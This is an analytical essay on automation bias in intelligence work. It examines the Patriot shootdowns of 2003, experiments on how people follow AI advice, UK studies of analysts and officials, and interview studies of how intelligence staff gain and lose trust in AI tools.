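# Reliance on machine outputs in working intelligence units: what interviews, field observation and investigations show

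## What would show that an intelligence unit relies too much on a machine?

An intelligence unit collects information, works out what it means and passes the result to someone who has to act on it. Armed forces, police forces and national agencies all run such units and divide the work in roughly the same way. Collectors gather the raw material by flying drones, intercepting communications or running informants. In units that use drones, much of that material is full-motion video (FMV), continuous footage that analysts watch live or review later. Screeners watch the live feed and tell the crew or the ground force what it shows. An all-source analyst combines the video with intercepts, informants' reports and everything else into one written assessment. Someone else, such as a commander, a police chief or a minister, makes the decision.

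Nearly everyone in this chain can now receive machine outputs, meaning anything a system gives an analyst to use. Software draws a box around a vehicle in a video frame, raises an alert when a phone moves, scores a person for risk, ranks a list of addresses, summarises fifty reports or drafts an answer to a question. Maven, the programme the Pentagon began in 2017 to detect objects in drone video, is a well-known source of such outputs. An output usually changes form as people pass it on. A box becomes the word "truck" in a screener's message, and the message becomes a line in an assessment. The commander who reads that line may not know that it began as a box, and so may rely too much on a machine without ever having looked at its screen.

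### Automation bias and its neighbours

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, defines automation bias as a person's tendency to over-rely on an automated system. A tighter definition is more useful for judging real events. Under it, automation bias is accepting a machine output, or the absence of one, when other available evidence should have prompted doubt. This covers two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when the software labels a farm truck as a rocket launcher and the analyst reports a launcher. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it, as when a real launcher drives through the frame, no box appears and nobody reports it.

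Over-reliance means following wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, makes the same distinction and describes appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Trust differs from reliance because it is an attitude. An analyst can distrust a system and still follow it because the shift is short-staffed.

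Confirmation bias is easy to mistake for automation bias. It means reading new evidence as support for what one already believes, whether or not a machine is involved. In the medical paper *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a doctor with confirmation bias gives too much weight to findings that fit the diagnosis already in mind, while a doctor with automation bias accepts the system's answer and stops looking. The two differ in where the belief started. An analyst who came on shift convinced that a compound houses a bomb-maker, and who welcomes an alert that fits, shows confirmation bias, because she would believe it without the alert. Both biases can also occur in the same case, when an alert gives the analyst the idea and she then reads everything else as support for it. An investigator therefore has to find out whether the belief or the alert came first.

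### A hundred alerts

Suppose a system sends 100 alerts in a week and 90 of them are right. Analyst A accepts all 100. Analyst B rejects eight of the ten wrong alerts and four of the right ones. Analyst C also rejects twelve, but more or less at random, so only one of them is wrong and eleven are right.

| | Agreement with the machine | Wrong alerts accepted | Right alerts rejected | Correct calls |
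|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 100% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 |
| Analyst B | 88% | 2 of 10 | 4 of 90 | 94 |
| Analyst C | 88% | 9 of 10 | 11 of 90 | 80 |

B and C agree with the machine equally often, but one makes fourteen more correct calls than the other. A supervisor with only the acceptance log could not see this difference and might well praise both for their independence.

A's perfect agreement doesn't prove automation bias either. A may have studied every alert but had only a blurred frame to go on for the ten wrong ones, and might have made the same mistakes without the machine. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) objects to counting agreement because the count mixes people who already held the same view with people who relied on the output. Experimenters avoid this problem by recording a person's answer before showing the advice. *Biased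 Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when the person's first answer was right, the advice was wrong, and the person changed the answer. This test can't be applied to an analyst who opens a video with the boxes already drawn, because the analyst never gives a first answer.

Whether B is better than A also depends on what the alerts are for. If each one may be a launcher about to fire on a town, four missed launchers could do more harm than eight false reports. If an accepted alert leads to an air strike, the false reports could do more harm. The table also leaves out whatever the machine failed to flag, so it shows no omission errors.

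People can also agree with a machine more often without getting better at spotting its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from a system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its final advice. Others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications. This second group followed the advice more often, whether or not it was right, and was no better at telling right advice from wrong. Seeing the separate assessments conflict did not change what people decided.

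### Four conditions

To call a mistake in a working unit automation bias, one has to show four things:

1. There was a machine output, or a silence where an output belonged, and it reached the person who made the judgement, if only through a colleague's message.
2. The output was wrong.
3. Contrary evidence was within reach, meaning the person could have seen it or asked for it in the time available.
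4. The person would probably have judged otherwise without the output.

Each condition rules out a different kind of failure. If tired people misread a video without using any software, they made an ordinary human mistake. If the output was right and the analyst ignored it, the failure is under-reliance. If nobody could have known the output was wrong, the fault lies with the machine or with whoever put it into service.

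The last condition is the hardest to establish, because it concerns the judgement the person would have made without the machine. An investigator has to infer that judgement from what the person believed just beforehand, what the orders allowed, or how similar people judged without the machine. Asking the person afterwards gives weak evidence, since people often cannot tell how far an output influenced them. The condition includes the word "probably" because proof is rarely available and investigators have to go by the balance of the evidence.

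### The test met once: Patriot, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks objects, its software classifies them, and then either an operator approves a launch or, in automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. Patriot crews are not intelligence analysts, but they also had to decide whether to believe a label that software had put on a track. Kahn and colleagues present the case as automation bias that the Army had built into its own habits. They attribute this to Army guidance that made automatic engagement the default, training that consisted largely of rote drills, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War.

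The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives enough detail to check each condition for one of the two aircraft, a Tornado that a Patriot missile hit on 22 March 2003 as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. A symbol on the Patriot crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. This machine output was wrong. The board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have, and that a descending Tornado fitted them.

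It is also fairly clear that the crew would have judged differently without the symbol. They were watching for ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot had no air defence role in that war beyond defending itself against anti-radiation missiles. Without the symbol, the crew had no reason or permission to fire at the aircraft.

It is debatable whether the battery's crew had contrary evidence within reach. They queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which identifies friendly aircraft by radio signal, and got no reply because the Tornado's equipment had a fault its own crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for another IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio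 through a neighbouring battery. Nearly everything the battery's crew could see was consistent with the machine's classification. But they had about a minute to decide, and the Ministry of Defence judged that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. They also had general grounds for doubt, because the sky was plainly full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board compared nine ballistic missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition sorties over the whole campaign, though nobody could have known those totals on the third night of the war. The condition is narrowly met, because a short wait would probably have revealed the error.

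The other aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18 that Patriot missiles hit on 2 April, is a less clear case of overreliance. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command concluded that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and that their operators grew "increasingly confident" as the reports matched. In the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people likewise followed the system more when they were shown that its photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed, although agreement made it no more accurate. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied both shootdowns, describes the launch differently. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the system fired because the batteries were in automatic mode. An Army board held that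 there was enough evidence at the time to stop the engagement, which Hawley dismisses as hindsight bias. If he is right about the order, the shootdown resulted partly from confusion over the mode and only partly from belief in a false track.

Evidence that operators relied too much on a machine does not settle who was to blame. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) called what the operators did automation bias but put most of the responsibility elsewhere. Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks, but operator training did not cover this, and the crews did what the Army had taught them.

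Teaching people to doubt the machine is also risky. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew, under great stress, reported a descending military one. The Navy trained its Aegis crews to put human judgement ahead of the system's. Because the system's output was right, automation bias does not explain the crew's error.

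### What experiments lead one to expect

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. The 9,000 participants, a thousand adults from each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, had to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the researchers described either as extensively tested or as still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

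The main result is that the predicted chance of people switching their answer after AI advice was 20% among those with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a middling background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge leading to overconfidence. But the measure counts switches from wrong answers to right ones as well as the reverse, so it shows how readily people move towards the machine's advice, and only indirectly whether they rely on it too much.

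*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) came closer to measuring error. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey, all 25 or younger and with some university education. The comparison was limited to the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, and to trials in which the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer. Cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and the public in 9.0%. Cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% and the public in 45.1%. These percentages are shares of all such trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they understate how often people erred when given each kind of advice. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Some of the gap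 may come from skill, since cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public only 52%, barely better than a coin toss. However, the gap remained after a statistical control for practice scores.

On these figures, under-reliance is the bigger problem, at least when people commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. The study could not detect omission errors because every participant had to judge every aircraft. Kahn and colleagues also make a distinction relevant to Patriot. They attribute over-reliance to the senior people who set the procedures, not to a biased operator, if those procedures instruct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, retraining operators would do little good.

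Most experiments of this kind use novices, as did 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Professionals who read images can do much worse than the cadets. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% for very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% for inexperienced ones. The wrong suggestions were planted and unusually frequent, so the drop may be a different size in a working clinic. But the readers could see the contrary evidence in the image throughout, which makes their task closer to that of a screener watching a video feed than that of a cadet sorting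 aircraft by tail shape.

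## What have UK intelligence staff told researchers?

Measurements like those in the mammogram experiment are hard to make on serving analysts, though the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has tried. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a short and rather jokey guide for people who build or buy such systems, explains that the laboratory usually tests whether an AI tool helps by measuring whether analysts get the right answer, how fast they work, which words they use, their heart rate and how demanding they find the task. These experiments helped less than Dstl had hoped. The armed forces have few people free to take part, so the results may never reach statistical significance. In real intelligence work, people also seldom find out what would have happened if they had decided differently. That makes it hard to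 establish two of the four conditions for automation bias: that the output was wrong and that the person would have judged otherwise without it.

Dstl's researchers observed and questioned intelligence experts using old systems and new AI ones, and talked to staff at all levels and to analysts outside defence. Analysts who work alongside some AI systems have reported feeling as though they were "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius", which suggests they keep checking the output, roughly the opposite of automation bias. Dstl also says that analysts often compare a system's answer with answers from elsewhere, and so learn about the system as well as the world. If the system gives no sign of how it reached its answer, analysts trust it less and work more slowly. Dstl's guide jokes that untrusted systems worth millions of pounds are gathering dust in dark cupboards around the world. Abandoned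 systems are evidence of under-reliance only if their outputs were good, and Dstl gives no accuracy figures for them.

The guide warns that if a tool is too helpful, its users may get bored and then describe their own experience inaccurately. This warning applies to every interview study. An analyst who has stopped checking a machine's answers may therefore be unlikely to mention it to an interviewer.

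### What analysts say they need

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has studied the use of AI in intelligence analysis more than once. In December 2022 it published *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* by Knack, Carter and Babuta. According to UKAuthority, a trade news site on public-sector technology, they consulted stakeholders and concluded that machine learning could help analysts sift large volumes of data and decide what to look at first. How analysts handle the output depends heavily on where they work, so anyone introducing a system needs to know that setting well. Explanations of how a model works tend to be mathematical, and analysts need to trust both the technology and what it produces.

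The study recommends explaining the same model differently to data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies. It also recommends that analysts help to prototype and test the models and screens they will use, and that they be able to call on data scientists for support. Knack described the difficulty as showing users the right amount of technical information to keep "the appropriate level of trust in the system". Trust could be too high or too low, but UKAuthority's account contains no example of either. The study lists what analysts would need, so it can't show how they behave once they have it.

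*Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis*, published by the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST), a British academic centre, examines what a good explanation would consist of. CREST's researchers treat explanation as the process by which two parties establish and maintain common ground. The parties have to agree on which features of a situation matter and why, and the "why" can have three levels. Suppose a system flags a lorry. At the first level, which CREST calls a cluster, the explanation is that this type of lorry, night-time stops and a certain warehouse tend to occur together. At the level of belief, it is that smugglers use the warehouse. At the level of policy, it is that police should therefore stop the lorry. A statistical model can usually provide the first kind of explanation, but the analyst often has to supply the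 other two.

In its guidelines, CREST recommends explanations that cover relevant causes and features, suit the audience, allow questions and, where necessary, help people to act. This is sensible advice, but CREST's summary presents it as a framework and mentions no interviews, so it adds little about what analysts do. Hepenstal and colleagues, whose 2019 paper is on CREST's reading list, did interview analysts. Richer explanations can also backfire, as in the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues. CREST's companion guide, *AI and senior managers*, also offers advice rather than findings, warning managers to be careful about how much they trust AI outputs.

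*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), by Hughes, Carter and colleagues at CETaS, is the fullest British study. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes all-source assessments for government, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned it. It examined how to present AI-enriched intelligence, meaning insight derived wholly or partly from machine learning or generative AI, to the senior people who act on it. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers reviewed the literature, held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, and ran an exercise with 16 senior officials. They also built on a 2020 review by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, which had recommended AI for processing language and images, filtering bulk data and analysing individuals' behaviour.

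Much of what the 30 participants wanted from AI was help with material they could not get through. Time pressure makes analysts limit an inquiry to the sources that look most relevant, and several participants said that the intelligence community does not make full use of open sources. Participants wanted software to triage and summarise sources and check them against each other. One feared that not using such software could lead to "intelligence failure". To use it safely, participants wanted time to experiment and a record of past uses, from which analysts could gauge a model's accuracy. One thought the assessment community should put "meaningful bumps in the road", so that people stop and question the machine's output.

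None of this describes an analyst who believed a machine too readily. Hughes and colleagues write that analysts may be less inclined to challenge AI outputs if they rely too much on the systems and see them as infallible because of their computing power. Unlike for many other statements in the study, they cite no interview for this. A participant interviewed on 21 August 2023 came closer to describing such an analyst, but also spoke only of what could happen. The participant suggested that an AI tool could return an expected and convenient answer so fast that the analyst paid less attention to other sources. The researchers list this under confirmation bias, which fits insofar as the analyst already expected the answer. But an analyst who stops looking because a machine has answered is also close to automation bias.

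The study gives two hypothetical examples of bias. In one, an early AI-based report of an imminent attack keeps influencing decision-makers' view of the threat after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower, which would be over-reliance. In the other, decision-makers ignore a system because a different one has recently failed in public, which would be under-reliance if the ignored system was right. Hughes and colleagues left out how far the assessment community already used AI, which they considered beyond the scope of an unclassified report. It is therefore unclear how many of the 30 were speaking from experience.

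### Sixteen officials and an invented classifier

The exercise came closer to showing how officials behave. On 24 January 2024 the researchers gathered 16 senior officials from various departments and agencies for a tabletop exercise on election security, in which participants talked through an imaginary crisis. The officials received assessments that supposedly drew on a machine-learning classifier, which is software that sorts items into categories. The researchers had invented both the classifier and its outputs, but kept the outputs technically plausible. They wanted to find out how much technical detail officials need before they will trust such intelligence in a high-stakes decision.

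The officials gave the AI-enriched intelligence much more scrutiny than other sources usually get. All of them were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of a model whose workings people can't interpret. They asked for verification they could understand, and for open-source and secret reporting to corroborate the model's output. A minority asked for technical details, such as where the system had been used before, how well it had performed in tests and how its developers had trained it. One official said they could not have made a policy decision "without prior expert discussion and assurance about the model". Another said they knew so little about AI that "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

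The officials trusted AI more to identify events than to work out causes, and this distinction has a reasonable basis. If a classifier detects 2,000 accounts posting the same false claim about polling stations within an hour, anyone with access can check the accounts. It is harder to establish whether a foreign government was behind the posts, because even if they resemble an earlier foreign campaign, someone in the UK may have copied it. The officials were willing to let AI-enriched intelligence start an investigation or guide further collection, but they did not think it justified high-stakes action on its own.

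This is closer to under-reliance than to automation bias, but it doesn't quite amount to under-reliance because the classifier was imaginary, so nobody can say how often it is right. The comparison with other sources is also loose, because the researchers compared the officials' scrutiny with what is typical for other intelligence and do not describe a second group that received the same insight from an informant or an intercept. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, by contrast, did vary whether the advice came from a human analyst or an algorithm.

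British officials also have good reason to ask for corroboration, whatever the source. In 2004, Lord Butler's review of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons found that several key judgements had not reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. The government responded by creating a professional head of intelligence assessment, whose office sets the standards that analysts now follow. Asking for corroboration becomes under-reliance when officials require more of it for a more reliable source than for a less reliable one, for example by acting on the word of an informant who is right seven times in ten but not on a classifier that is right nine times in ten. The exercise can't show whether any of the 16 would have applied this double standard.

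Corroboration may also be less independent than it looks. Interviewees thought AI was well suited to checking sources against each other. Hughes and colleagues use the same task as an example of a role so minor that telling decision-makers about it might only overload them. An official who asks for a second source to back up a model could therefore get one that another model had vetted, without being told. Sources could also agree without being independent, since the study describes chains in which one model's outputs become another's inputs, and loops in which a biased model influences collection, so that it receives similarly biased data and grows more confident.

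Hughes and colleagues note that the officials may have shown the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to behave differently when they know someone is observing them. Any such effect probably made them more cautious, since senior officials have reason to look careful in front of researchers and colleagues. They could also ask for more evidence without consequence, because no real election was at risk. The researchers add that participants with technical expertise led the conversation and that the others missed out on parts of it. The 16 officials therefore did not give 16 independent opinions, and the few with technical expertise may have influenced the rest.

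The study covers strategic decisions, the kind that permanent secretaries and ministers make. It deliberately excludes operational and tactical decisions, intelligence from allies, the use of AI-enriched intelligence to justify investigations or warrants, and attacks on the AI systems themselves. The officials could ask for a briefing or more reporting, whereas the Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute. The officials' behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how people in the crew's position would act, even if both groups had the same attitude to machines.

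### From many measures to one rating

The officials were wary partly because they knew a classifier was involved. In practice, the way assessments reach them may leave them knowing very little about it. British analysts express uncertainty using the Probability Yardstick, which ties phrases such as "likely" to ranges of probability, and an analytical confidence rating, which indicates how firm the basis for a judgement is. Senior readers have little time and usually take these ratings at face value. One participant in the CETaS interviews thought a report had gone wrong if its reader needed any skill to interpret it.

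To fit AI into this system, Hughes and colleagues propose what they call dimensionality reduction. The intelligence analyst should first have several measures of a model's technical uncertainty, such as its error rates, precision (the share of flagged items that really belong in the category) and recall (the share of real cases that the model flags). Precision and recall both change with the threshold, the score at which the model starts to flag items. The analyst should also have the model's provenance and the origin of its training data. She then reduces all this to two dimensions, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, and combines them into one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating helps to determine which Yardstick phrase goes into the assessment and how the assessment describes analytical confidence.

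A made-up example shows how a weak model can be accepted. A model screens 10,000 social media accounts, of which 100 belong to a covert campaign. It flags 90 of those 100, along with 99 (1%) of the 9,900 genuine accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine accounts | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All accounts | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The model has classified 9,891 accounts correctly, so its accuracy is 98.9%. If it did equally well at the last three elections, it is also highly consistent, and a conscientious analyst might give a high confidence rating based on those two figures. But only 90 of the 189 flagged accounts, or 48%, belong to the campaign, so an official who acts against a flagged account is slightly more likely to target an innocent user than a hostile one. A model that flagged nothing would have been 99% accurate.

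The analyst could have seen the problem at the start, when she still had the precision figure. If she takes "accuracy" to mean precision, she avoids this problem but overlooks recall, and with it the campaign accounts that the model missed. Any single figure leaves something out. A model can also be consistent by making the same mistake every year. Even a good record can go out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Vela and colleagues, which found that machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases as new data drifted away from their training data.

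The last step combines the model's rating with the doubts about every other source, so an official who reads "likely" can't tell whether the uncertainty comes from an unreliable informant or an unreliable model. If the judgement proves wrong because of the model, it would be hard to accuse the official of automation bias, since the contrary evidence stayed with the analyst and the official could hardly have seen it. The analyst might be guilty of it if she saw the model's poor precision and passed the output on anyway. If she received only a summary score, the fault lies earlier in the process. The same officials who were so careful with a classifier they knew about could therefore depend on another without noticing.

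There is still a good case for some simplification. Analysts already condense their doubts about human sources in this way, and few ministers can work through a table of error rates in a meeting. The researchers cite evidence to the Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, struggled with statistics and charts during the pandemic. They propose giving everyone a plain assessment, with a technical annex for those who ask. The annex would help the readers who ask for it, but only a minority requested technical detail in the exercise.

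Participants generally thought that most final reports need only say that AI had played a part. One reasoned that details about a tool could lead decision-makers to give it more weight and discard other sources, which runs against the rest of the findings. This is the clearest concern about over-reliance among officials that CETaS attributes to a participant. It also fits the car-price experiment, where more detail led people to follow the system more often.

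Hughes and colleagues hold the analyst responsible for evaluating a model's error rates and taking its limits into account. They also admit that checking AI outputs by hand could use up the time the AI had saved, so the check that protects the official is the step that a busy unit is most likely to skip. To reduce the burden on individual analysts, they recommend a formal accreditation programme for AI systems in intelligence work, because the government had no agreed minimum technical standards when they wrote.

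### Has the caution lasted?

Hughes and colleagues wrote that as AI becomes part of daily life, officials may naturally seek less assurance, and may stop expecting reporting that people can interpret to back up a model's output. They recommended short expert briefings before high-stakes meetings, but thought these might eventually become unnecessary. They also recommended training decision-makers "to build their trust" in assessments that draw on AI. The UK government's news release accompanying the study, *AI will be key to future national security decision making* (2024), had a similar slant, leading with the benefits of adopting AI and mentioning the added uncertainty further down.

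If officials trust AI more because they have got used to it, that doesn't mean a particular model has proved reliable. An official who has had two good years with a chatbot at home knows nothing more about the precision of a classifier at GCHQ. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with a middling background in AI switched to its advice most readily. A basic briefing could move an official into that middle group, which is a further concern. This doesn't prove that such officials would make more mistakes, but it is a reason to test the briefings before relying on them.

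CETaS later published *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (2025) with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, on whether AI can warn of geopolitical crises. The challenges it discusses for analysts include scarce and inconsistent data and the difficulty of modeling individuals' decisions. The second is close to the officials' doubts about causes, since a crisis often depends on what one leader decides. In spring 2025, SCSP and CETaS judged that AI systems still struggled to predict unforeseen flashpoints reliably, but expected rapid progress. Their judgement therefore supports the officials' caution about the systems of that time but gives little guidance about later ones.

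*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, January 2026) used interviews and focus groups to study the businesses that test and certify AI systems. It found that a range of factors still limited both the supply of these services and the demand for them. Officials who wanted independent assurance in 2024 might therefore still have trouble getting it. If they have since become more willing to act on AI-enriched intelligence, certification of the models is unlikely to be the reason.

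At least one writer on intelligence in the United States now has the opposite worry. *Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that current policy and tradecraft can't resolve how to prevent over-reliance on AI or audit its influence on a judgement. It argues for reform and concerns generative AI in American agencies, so it can't show that the British officials have changed their minds. But its first recommendation is that analysts mark which parts of their work came from AI and describe the prompts they used, which is much more than the one-line notice that most of the British participants had thought sufficient.

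## What do analysts describe when asked about particular incidents?

Most of the British participants talked about what an AI system might do to an analyst's judgement, or what they would want before trusting one. Interviewers can learn more about what people actually do by asking them to reconstruct one real event in detail, a method the psychologist John Flanagan set out in 1954 as the critical incident technique. Stephen Dorton, an American human factors researcher, has since used it to ask intelligence staff how they came to trust or distrust particular AI systems.

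### One event at a time

Dorton and Stanley (2024), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, a report for the non-profit research organisation MITRE, give the full list of questions for such an interview. It takes 30 to 45 minutes and goes roughly like this:

1. The interviewer asks the person to think of an AI system they work with and really trust or distrust, and then of an event, or a series of events, that made them gain or lose that trust.
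2. The person describes the background: whether they had a say in adopting the system, what training they received, what the system does, how often they use it and how critical the task is.
3. The person tells the story of the event. This takes up most of the time, and the interviewer can ask about anything in it.
4. The interviewer asks whether it was clear why the system did what it did, and whether the person now uses it differently.
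5. The person rates their trust before the event, after it and at the time of the interview. A 0 means assuming that everything the system does is wrong, and a 10 means assuming that everything it does is right.
6. Anyone who lost trust says what they wish they had known. Everyone says what it would take to move their trust to the opposite extreme.

An analyst asked whether she checks a system's alerts will probably say yes, because analysts are supposed to. If the interviewer asks about a particular night when an alert turned out to be false, she has to describe what was on the screen, who she called and what she told the watch officer. She may misremember, but the interviewer can press her on the details and notice where her actions differ from her opinions.

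General opinions about AI don't show what analysts did in particular incidents. In the US National Intelligence University's *Caracristi Monographs* series, Wolfberg (2022) systematically reviews the concerns people have raised about machine learning in the US intelligence community, the reasons for them and the proposed solutions. A review like this can show which worries are common, but people can worry about over-reliance without having seen it, so it isn't evidence that any analyst accepted a wrong output. Vogel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intelligence Analysis*, discusses the human factors to consider before designing or deploying AI for intelligence work, which also isn't a record of what analysts did.

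The set interview questions don't cover whether the output was right, what other evidence the person had at the time, or what they would have concluded without the system. The interviewer learns about these only if they come up in the story, yet they are three of the four conditions for calling a mistake automation bias. The opening question also limits the stories to events that people noticed. An analyst who accepted a false alert and never found out it was false has no mistake to report, and she might describe that alert as the event that made her trust the system.

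### Thirty incidents

In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) used the technique with 29 people and collected 30 incidents, as one person described two. The participants included collectors and analysts from various intelligence disciplines, and had worked in many organisations in the US military and intelligence community. All the incidents happened before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and involved older kinds of software, such as classifiers, mapping tools and search tools.

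To compare the stories, the researchers coded each one for the presence or absence of factors that psychologists had already linked to trust. According to Dorton and Stanley, the coders in the 2022 study worked independently, settled their disagreements and calculated how well they had agreed. Explainability and the system's performance were the most prominent factors, and most incidents involved two or more. For example, if a tool raises a false alarm that nobody can explain, the user has two reasons to doubt it, and the lack of an explanation makes the error more worrying.

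Dorton and Harper's *Trustable AI*, an article from an earlier stage of the study, covers nine incidents from naval intelligence. Participants gained trust during four of the incidents and lost it during five.

| Factor | Gained trust (4 incidents) | Lost trust (5 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability: understanding what the system does, how and why | 3 | 5 |
| Utility: whether the system helps with the task | 3 | 3 |
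| Reputation: other people's endorsement | 2 | 0 |
| Errors and false alarms | 0 | 3 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 |

Nine stories are too few for percentages to mean much. Two of the five people who lost trust did not mention errors or false alarms, and two of the four who gained trust were influenced by other people's endorsement. One of them trusted a tool a little before ever using it, because the team he or she was joining already did. That may have been sensible, but this trust in colleagues was only as well founded as their knowledge of the tool.

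### What a change in trust can mean

Whether an analyst is right to lose trust in a tool depends on how accurate the tool is. Suppose a tool is right seven times out of ten and, for simplicity, that a trust rating of 7 is therefore about right. After a false alarm, one analyst's rating drops from 9 to 7 and another's from 7 to 3. The first now has a better idea of when to believe the tool, while the second will probably reject many correct outputs. Gains in trust can also help or hurt, since a rise from 4 to 7 is an improvement but a rise from 7 to 10 is a mistake. The interviewers asked for ratings before and after the event, but to tell these cases apart they would also need to know how often each tool was right, which the interview does not measure.

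People can also lose trust in a system because they don't know how to act on its output, even when they believe it. Dorton and Stanley cite users of a geospatial system that coloured areas of a map red, yellow or green. The users believed the colours were correct, but one asked whether red meant never going there or just being more alert. They needed better instructions. Coders count this as lost trust, but it doesn't involve accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one.

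An all-source analyst in the naval group called one tool an essential part of the job and said that being unable to use it would be "a mission failure for me". An analyst who depends on a tool this much might keep using it after losing trust in it, and only check it more carefully.

### A threat off the coast of Virginia

Dorton and Harper heard about an incident on an aircraft carrier during its pre-deployment qualifications off Virginia. A watch supervisor came back from a short break to find that a junior watchstander had reported a dangerous but unlikely aerial threat to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's response to attack. The officer nearly called general quarters, which sends the crew to battle stations, before realising that the threat couldn't be there, given the ship's location, the distance and other intelligence about where the threat was. The software automatically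 labelled a track as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The watchstander didn't know about this setting, and the system didn't explain the label.

This comes close to meeting all four conditions for automation bias. The watchstander received a machine output, and at least some contrary evidence was available, because anyone on watch knew that the ship was off Virginia. It's hard to imagine why the watchstander would have reported this threat without the label. Whether the output was wrong is less clear. The label was wrong as an identification but may have been right as a statement of the worst case, and the watchstander didn't know it was meant that way. The fault therefore lies partly with whoever trained the watchstander and whoever designed the display.

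Dorton and Harper warn that such a mistake in contested waters could lead to another Vincennes. The Patriot shootdown of the Tornado is a closer match, because in both cases the software's label was wrong and took no account of which threats were plausible in the region. Unlike the Patriot crew, the tactical action officer had enough information and time to notice the error.

The officer lost trust in the watchstander, the supervisor and their whole section, and they needed nearly half the deployment to earn it back. Some of this distrust was reasonable, since the section had passed on a label without asking whether it made sense. But the watchstander became afraid to make decisive calls, and Dorton and Harper point out that the officer might have hesitated if the section had reported a real threat. The commission error therefore created a risk of under-reliance, and the officer doubted the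 people more than the setting that had misled them.

### Using a tool less, or for less

A signals intelligence collector in the naval group adjusted more successfully. The collector knew how the system worked and had learned that it was good at noticing signals but bad at identifying them, so he or she used it as a tipper, a source of hints about where to look, and left identification to people. Dorton and Stanley quote a signals user, possibly the same person, who said that the team used its system "just for detection as a tipper". The collector's trust rose for detection and fell for identification, a difference that a single trust rating would hide. Both changes were in the right direction if the collector had judged the system's strengths correctly.

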